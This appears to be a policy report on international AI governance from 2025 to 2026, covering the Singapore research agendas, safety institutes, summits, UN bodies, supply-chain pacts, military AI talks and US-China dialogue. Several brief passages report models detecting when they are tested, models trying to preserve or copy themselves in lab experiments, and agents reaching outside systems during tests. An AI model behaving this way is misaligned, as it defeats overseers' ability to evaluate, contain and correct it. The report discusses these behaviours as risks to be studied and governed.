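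*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that builds on the report, puts the number of governments backing the report at 33. In the 2026 version of the agenda, Casper and Mindermann give 29 national governments. The larger figure probably includes the European Union and two other international organisations that nominated experts, so the real drop is likely to be smaller. But Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States, previously an important backer, had declined to support the new edition of the report.

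The report recommends no policies, so it can affect spending only indirectly. It has affected other agreements more directly, since the organisers of the Singapore meetings took their division of technical safety work from it.

### The two Singapore documents

Singapore's government has twice brought scientists, companies and officials together to agree on research priorities. For the 2025 document, an eight-member committee prepared a draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and published research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US standards agency, NIST. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds to keep the points that had broad support. They used much the same method in 2026.

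| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Steering group | 8 people, 2 of them from Chinese organisations | 14 people, 5 of them from Chinese organisations |
| Main research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Large Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
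| US federal bodies | None | None |
| Extra material | Glossary | Glossary, priorities by policy area, companion report on AI agents |

#### Who took part

The 2026 contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Staff from four large Chinese companies also joined, which is probably the biggest change in membership, because the Chinese contributors in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes. Nobody from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot AI is on the 2026 list. The last three are Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, so the group made open-weight safety a priority without several of the companies that would have to act on it.

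Officials came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU AI Office, India's technology ministry and several Singaporean agencies. China's contributors included two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works under the industry ministry. No US government body appears on the 2026 list. The only American public official on the 2025 list worked for New York City's technology office. Many Americans contributed in both years, but they came mainly from universities, companies and non-profits.

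All the contributors took part as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their employers. Listing a ByteDance researcher or an EU AI Office official as a contributor therefore does not commit either organization to spending anything.

#### What changed in a year

In 2025, societal resilience was a short part of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann made it a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of accidents and misuse cases had shown that prevention was not enough. They also moved some existing work into it, such as tracking how models and AI-generated content spread, and added material on responding to incidents.

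The 2026 document gives more weight to four problems:

- **Misuse.** New models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities that people found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. The research priorities include faster ways to repair software and better studies of how much help a model gives an attacker.
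- **Open-weight models.** Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, depending on the ability in question. Careful filtering of the training data is currently the safeguard that users find hardest to undo, so the priorities include better filters and tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to cause harm.
- **AI agents.** These are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing them, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Some of the principles already have workable tools, but methods for managing many agents at once are still at the research stage.
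- **Models that undermine oversight.** Models can now often tell when somebody is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. Developers also use AI to supervise other AI, and their staff may struggle to check whether that supervision works. The document calls for tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, and for ways to verify the AI supervisors.

The scientists were already concerned about containing AI agents when they met, two months before the public learned that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside systems during tests. Their concern rested partly on laboratory experiments in which models had tried, under specific conditions, to preserve themselves or copy themselves elsewhere.

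#### A list or a ranking?

In the 2026 document, Casper and Mindermann mainly list the research directions that experts judge most urgent in seven policy areas. They do not rank the areas or estimate what each would cost. Child safety and consumer protection appear alongside biological weapons and loss of control. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research.

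More than 100 people commented on the draft, which helps explain this. It is much easier for a group that large to agree that a topic deserves research than to agree that it deserves more money than another topic. The resulting consensus is broad but leaves each funder free to carry on as before. A government that pays only for cyber defence and one that pays only for child protection could both truthfully claim to be following it.

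The document comes closest to a ranking where it names five kinds of work that would help in every policy area:

- agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk
- secure facilities where outsiders can test models
- better safety management inside organisations
- shared reporting of incidents
- chips with built-in checks that let a company or state prove it kept a promise without revealing secrets

A funder who is unsure which harm matters most could reasonably start with these, because they are useful whichever it is. Several are also among the safer kinds of work for rivals to share.

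Singaporean officials hope the agenda will guide cooperation. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, representatives of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the 2025 version as a research roadmap and a common language for governments, including those in Southeast Asia, and expect to keep revising it. But neither version has its own fund or requires contributors to report how they have acted on it. The agenda may have influenced individual grant-makers, though it is hard to find a budget that changed because of it.

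### A channel between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings where senior scientists from China and Western countries discuss severe AI risks and sign a public statement. The main conveners have been Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and two computer scientists in China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. All four also sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee.

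| Meeting | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Register models above a set level of capability; spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Prevent AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their makers |
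| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for AI emergencies; make developers demonstrate that their systems are safe; create international funds for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require safety assurances from developers; agree on limits that others can verify; invest in systems that are safe by design |

These statements are much more specific than the Singapore documents. The Ditchley Park statement gave a share of spending, and the Beijing statement named behaviour that no AI system should show. Small groups can agree on specifics more easily, and these participants had been invited partly because they already took severe risks seriously. Their agreement shows that some leading scientists in both China and the West are concerned about such risks, but not what scientists in either place think on average or what their governments will pay for.

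Bengio and Yao were among those who proposed the same one-third target in the journal *Science* in 2024. The Dialogues, the *Science* paper and the Singapore documents are partly the work of the same people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

In October 2026, a larger group of about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a narrower request. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, and did not think voluntary promises were enough. Outsiders could check whether governments had created such a body more easily than whether they had answered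 a general call for more research. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

### The Network of safety institutes

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Its absence probably makes sensitive tests easier to discuss, but it also means the members write common methods without a country that develops many of the leading open-weight models.

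The founding members planned to cooperate on research, develop common testing practices, find shared ways to interpret the results, and include countries at different stages of development. Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, mostly as separate national commitments. Part of the American share was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

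#### Joint tests

The Network's joint tests are its clearest examples of collaboration, because members contributed staff and worked on the same problem.

| Exercise | What members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's results |
| Second exercise, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check automated grading |
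| Third exercise, published July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber abilities | Testing agents raises new problems of method |

In the second exercise, members tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and ways around a model's safeguards. A language model graded the answers and people checked its grades. Few institutes could have covered so many languages alone, so pooling effort had an obvious benefit.

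The third exercise shows how members with different priorities can work together. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia contributed to both, with technical help from its national science agency's data division and three other organisations. Singapore and Britain could each lead the work they cared about and share what they learned about testing agents, without having to agree on which danger was worse.

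The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in comparing the models' scores. That was sensible at such an early stage, but it limits what a government can learn about risk from the exercise. The joint tests show that institutes will assign staff to shared work on methods, but not that any member has given up one of its own priorities for another's.

#### A new name and a narrower purpose

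In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and emphasised that public trust would help people and businesses adopt AI.

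The United States had removed "safety" from its institute's name six months earlier. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes a similar change to the institute's consortium of companies and researchers. A name without "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the Network, though the official announcement did not give this as a reason.

The new purpose is also easier to agree on. Governments that disagree about whether bias, cyberattacks or loss of control matters most can still agree that an evaluator should report the uncertainty in its results. A safety regulator and a company that wants to sell more AI can use the same measurement methods.

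#### What the institutes agreed in 2026

In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the Network's main conclusions from San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as finding the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use
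- check the results for errors
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, how much evaluators should publish, how flexible their report templates should be, or what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are limited. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but not on how to do it.

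Members returned to some of these questions in Seoul in July 2026, when the Network completed its first best-practice document, a guide for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model). It covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, and keeping records that help find mistakes. The guide builds on NIST's guidance, so American technical work still influences the Network even though the United States opposes international rules.

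Three institutes also published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete system in realistic conditions. Canada's institute recommended publishing as much as possible, except details that could help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or get around safeguards.

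France's institute advised evaluators to set priorities by asking what decision a test will inform, who will make it and what result would change it. It also advised them to begin with quick tests and go deeper only if they find something. An institute that follows this advice should waste less money on tests nobody uses. But governments can't use the advice to decide whether to spend more on the risk of biological weapons or the risk of fraud, because the answer depends on which decisions they care about.

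#### Methods without access

Common methods are of little use to an institute without access to the models. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both countries were members of the Network, which Britain was coordinating.

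The administration reversed the policy in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode suggests that access to models still depends on relations between governments, and that membership of the Network does not guarantee it.

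Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to connect the Network to a 40-member United Nations scientific panel on AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that the Singapore documents and the main scientific reports have developed largely in isolation. Linking them could reduce duplication and give more countries a say in what institutes measure. It would also bring in more priorities, which might make it harder for the Network to agree on anything beyond method.

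### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for alignment and control research, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million (about 21 per cent) from OpenAI.

The backers include public bodies, companies and private funders:

- **Public and publicly supported bodies:** UK AISI, two British research funders, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research
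- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- **Private funders:** Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and several others

Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada and Australia have public institutions among the backers. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is a backer. Britain had already chosen the subject, so the partners did not have to negotiate a common view of all AI risks, and funders with other priorities could stay out.

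#### How the project chooses grants

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks. They first submitted a short proposal. Reviewers judged whether it was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications.

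The funders share the work of finding and reviewing proposals, but they do not pool all their money. UK AISI's *How to apply* explains that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. This probably makes joining easier for a company or foreign government that would not leave the whole funding decision to Britain.

It could also let a company steer research away from awkward questions about its products. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* denies that the company's grant influences selection and says the money funds additional projects that have already passed review. The published rules do not stop funders from using their own criteria, so outsiders have to rely partly on OpenAI's word.

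#### What the money bought

The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. The successful teams came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so the money was not spread very widely even though the competition was open to the world.

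The funders pooled their money but spread it across very different approaches. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one team building an AI system with as little capacity for independent action as possible. Another is using economic theory to study how rules and incentives affect AI behaviour, and a third is trying to make the results of training easier to predict. OpenAI argued for funding work that would still matter if today's leading methods fail.

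The project directed money to a chosen priority, which is hard to show for any of the scientific statements. It is less clear how much of that money was additional, because some backers might have funded alignment research anyway, and the published figures do not show whether they would have. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's contribution, because the company joined after reviewers had assessed the proposals and its money allowed the project to fund more of them.

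The larger weakness is that the funding may not continue. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* told researchers that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A single round can start 60 projects, but researchers who want to hire staff or build a laboratory need to know whether more money will be available when their grants run out.

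## Which groups of states have formed around different priorities?

Many states belong to several international groups that discuss AI. These groups have different priorities, which depend largely on their members and on who hosts their meetings. The leaders' summits began in 2023 with a focus on severe risks from frontier models, but by 2026 they were mostly about access to AI and its benefits. The United States and China each lead a newer group, United Nations talks are open to every country, and states discuss military AI separately.

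### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Main priorities | Who signed the main statement | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious misuse and loss of control of frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
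| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusion, sustainability and AI in the public interest | 58 signatories, including China | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills and adoption | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund, including the United States and China | About 30 of the countries that took part |

Britain kept the first summit's focus narrow. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. Ministers in Seoul still agreed to work out when a model's risks would be too severe without safeguards. China did not sign their statement, for reasons that remain unclear.

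France dropped "safety" from the title of its meeting, the AI Action Summit. Britain and the United States took part but refused to sign the statement. The British government thought the text was vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The Trump administration did not explain its refusal in detail, but Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

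India then organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, only one of which was about secure and trusted AI. Under that pillar, the AI Impact Summit's declaration (2026) supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools. It does not mention loss of control or weapons. The declaration has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

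The declaration attracted more signatures than any of the earlier ones, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that the text required little of its signatories. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration did not restrict its actions. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) reported that about 118 countries took part, so roughly 30 did not endorse the declaration.

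Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

#### Did severe risks lose their place?

The first argument for the new agenda is that a summit about access gives more countries a reason to come, since most have little to do at a summit about models that only a few can build. Wide participation also helps with weakest-link problems such as cybercrime.

The argument against focusing summits on access is that leaders have little time for AI, and time spent on access is not available for severe risks. A leaders' summit can put pressure on companies that a meeting of scientists can't. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, but the New Delhi summit set no comparable deadline. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because he thought AI was advancing too fast for such a relaxed agenda. The New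 Delhi declaration also gave governments no agreed way to respond to the AI agent incidents later that year.

Technical work on severe risks continued through the Network of safety institutes and the Singapore meetings. But the summits no longer drew the attention of presidents and prime ministers, who can change budgets and laws, to those risks. That is a real loss, though it is hard to know whether leaders would have acted if they had kept talking about catastrophe.

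### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss what to do. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN justifies the Dialogue by arguing that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

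The panel's subjects include the environment, human rights and child safety. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found in its first report that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence.

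The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that more than 4,000 people from about 170 countries attended. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, a guarantee of access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. None of these proposals became commitments at the meeting. General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock said it was too early to discuss the size of a proposed UN fund for AI.

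People and organisations sent more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations for Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top priority. Most other groups, including companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. The contributors chose to take part, so their rankings don't measure world opinion, but they help explain why summits run by governments have moved towards access.

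*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared governments' statements and found them divided over human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Access to AI was the only theme that both came up repeatedly and might lead to commitments.

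States that prioritise human rights have another venue, the Council of Europe, whose AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence.

The Dialogue may end after its next meeting, in New York in May 2027, because it has no mandate beyond that. The scientific panel has three years. Baerbock told a Geneva audience that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She wants smaller coalitions to act on child safety without waiting for everyone else.

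The UN has also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. It will focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, objects that it has no members from civil society organisations, which are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. Its membership makes it more likely to prioritise access than restrictions on the companies represented on it.

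### The G7 and Pax Silica

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its main work on AI in 2023, when Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems and later a framework for companies to report how they follow it. G7 ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their June statements.

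France hosted that leaders' meeting in Évian and made child safety a prominent topic. The leaders supported chatbots that adjust to a child's age and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse images. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The G7 suits detailed work on common rules because its members have similar economies and mostly trust one another, but China and most developing countries have no vote in it.

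The United States has built a larger group around economic security. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Its declaration is not binding. Speakers at a Brookings Institution discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought many members mainly wanted to secure continued access to American frontier models after the US government had delayed the release of one.

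In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the American use of the term "superintelligence", and feared losing some of their freedom to regulate. A few days later the United States, India and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes it as a way to protect critical minerals, chip design and energy networks, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links it to competition with China.

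The members of Pax Silica are worried that a rival could cut off the chips and materials they need. The group does little about misuse or loss of control.

### China's new organisation and BRICS

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it there. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. According to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, and the founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan.

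The agreement's stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China's offers to members have been more specific. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Xi also wanted AI to stay under human control and objected to governments stretching the idea of national security, a clear reference to American export controls.

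AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted 10 African countries among WAICO's 29 founders, although some speakers at the Brookings discussion thought few had joined. Those speakers also saw WAICO as more of a show than a set of commitments. That criticism is harder to dismiss, because the organisation has yet to demonstrate what it can do that China could not do alone. They thought Chinese open-weight models had so far increased other countries' capacity more than Chinese diplomacy had.

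BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has a similar agenda but no AI organisation. In a statement on AI issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders called for the UN to lead on governance and stressed national sovereignty, development and fair access to technology. India, which took over the chair in 2026, made much the same case for access at its own summit. BRICS members agree that a few rich countries should not control AI, but India also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, so the group is not a bloc against the United States.

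### How hosts and middle powers shape the agenda

A summit's host usually chooses the title, invites the guests and writes the first draft of the statement. Other countries can ask for changes, but editing a draft is easier than replacing its subject. Britain invited a fairly small group to discuss frontier models. France invited the French developer Mistral AI to the Évian summit alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies. India, where many people lack affordable computing power, gave the most space to access.

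Governments can choose the venue that suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. China does well in large meetings where many developing countries share its emphasis on access. The United States sent only a working-level White House adviser to the UN Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and growth. It strongly supports Pax Silica, where it sets the terms. The European Union joined Pax Silica but, to defend its own law, resisted a version that might limit its power to regulate.

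Smaller countries often join rival groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil helped found WAICO, belongs to BRICS, attended the Évian summit as a guest and campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These countries would lose bargaining power by committing to one side, because each great power could then take them for granted.

By brokering talks, middle powers gain influence that their AI industries would not give them. South Korea co-hosted a civilian AI summit in 2024 and held a summit on military AI the same year. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue. Switzerland presided over the weapons talks in 2026 and will host the next leaders' summit. A broker learns early what each side will accept, can get its own concerns into the text, and may attract investment and prestige.

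Brokers are limited to what the powerful countries will tolerate. A host that wants both Washington and Beijing to sign tends to remove whatever either one dislikes, and firm obligations are the easiest to remove. This may be why New Delhi got both signatures. Winning agreement on severe risks would take a different kind of broker, with enough technical staff to propose checks that both sides could accept.

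### Military AI

Most civilian forums leave out military AI. This makes agreement easier, since defence ministries rarely let other officials negotiate limits on weapons. But developers can sell the same models to hospitals and armies. At the UN Dialogue, Guterres acknowledged that the meeting was about civilian AI but warned that the technology "does not respect that line" between civilian and military use.

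#### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China declined.

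Neither country's refusal came with a detailed public explanation. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, thought some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. (Trump and Xi's understanding on military decisions belongs with the US-China talks.)

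#### The autonomous weapons talks

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving that attack. Once someone switches it on, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of the target, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous.

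Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, an expert group had agreed on the elements of possible rules but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

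Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention under which the UN talks are held works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Several formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

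The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Guterres had wanted such an agreement finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest.

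The result is a modest advance, because governments have moved from discussing the subject to drafting rules. The choice of venue also matters. A month earlier, in a General Assembly committee where no single country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Some observers and former military officers now think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties bind their members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come sooner and be stricter, but leave out some of the countries that make the most weapons.

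### Which groups changed what their members did?

The early leaders' summits have the best record. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, where governments also commissioned the scientific report that later agreements relied on. Britain already had a team working on frontier AI, so its institute was not solely a result of the summit. After the Seoul summit, companies including Meta and xAI published safety frameworks close to the Paris deadline, although some companies have since loosened their commitments.

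The G7 has changed what some companies disclose. About 20 organisations filed the first reports under the Hiroshima framework in 2025, but they chose what to include and faced no penalty for leaving things out. Pax Silica has begun to spend money and plans three grants or similar agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. The first project is to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. This may make supplies more secure, but it does not test or restrain any AI model.

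It is hard to find a government that changed its conduct because of the New Delhi declaration, the BRICS statement or the REAIM principles. The Paris summit also produced little beyond a statement, though it did launch a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. The UN panel has written a report, and WAICO has a founding agreement and a headquarters city. Either body could still affect what governments do, but both are too new to judge.

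The summits that changed behaviour gave particular organisations a task, such as setting up an institute or publishing a framework by a certain date, without legally binding them to do it. So a treaty may not be necessary for work that companies and governments were already willing to do. The autonomous weapons talks are a harder case because the countries that would have to give up the most are refusing to be bound.

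| Venue | Members or supporters | Stated priorities | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 87 countries and two organisations on the 2026 list | Severe risks at first; now access, skills and adoption | None |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies; the EU also takes part | Child safety, supply chains, conduct of AI developers | None |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all 193 UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Access, safety, human rights, shared evidence | None |
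| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that join | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Binds states that ratify it |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories after June 2026 | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment | None |
| WAICO | 29 founding states, led by China | Development, access, safe and fair AI | Treaty to establish the organisation |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | UN leadership, national sovereignty, access | None |
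| REAIM | 35 signatories in 2026 | Human responsibility for military AI, testing, training | None |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Rules for autonomous weapons | Existing protocols bind states that accept them; status of new rules undecided |

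## What have the United States and China agreed to work on?

The United States and China lead rival groups of states, but they have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. They have agreed to discuss its risks, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They have not published a definition of an incident, and neither government wants the talks to slow AI development.

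### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views on risks and governance |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Dialogue established; incident channel agreed |
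| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions, according to the US side |

At the Geneva talks, China argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Both positions came up again in 2026. China sent officials from at least six ministries and agencies, so even a simple question about AI may have to go through several offices in Beijing.

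The nuclear understanding came six months later, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a mistake in either task could mislead the person who decides. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

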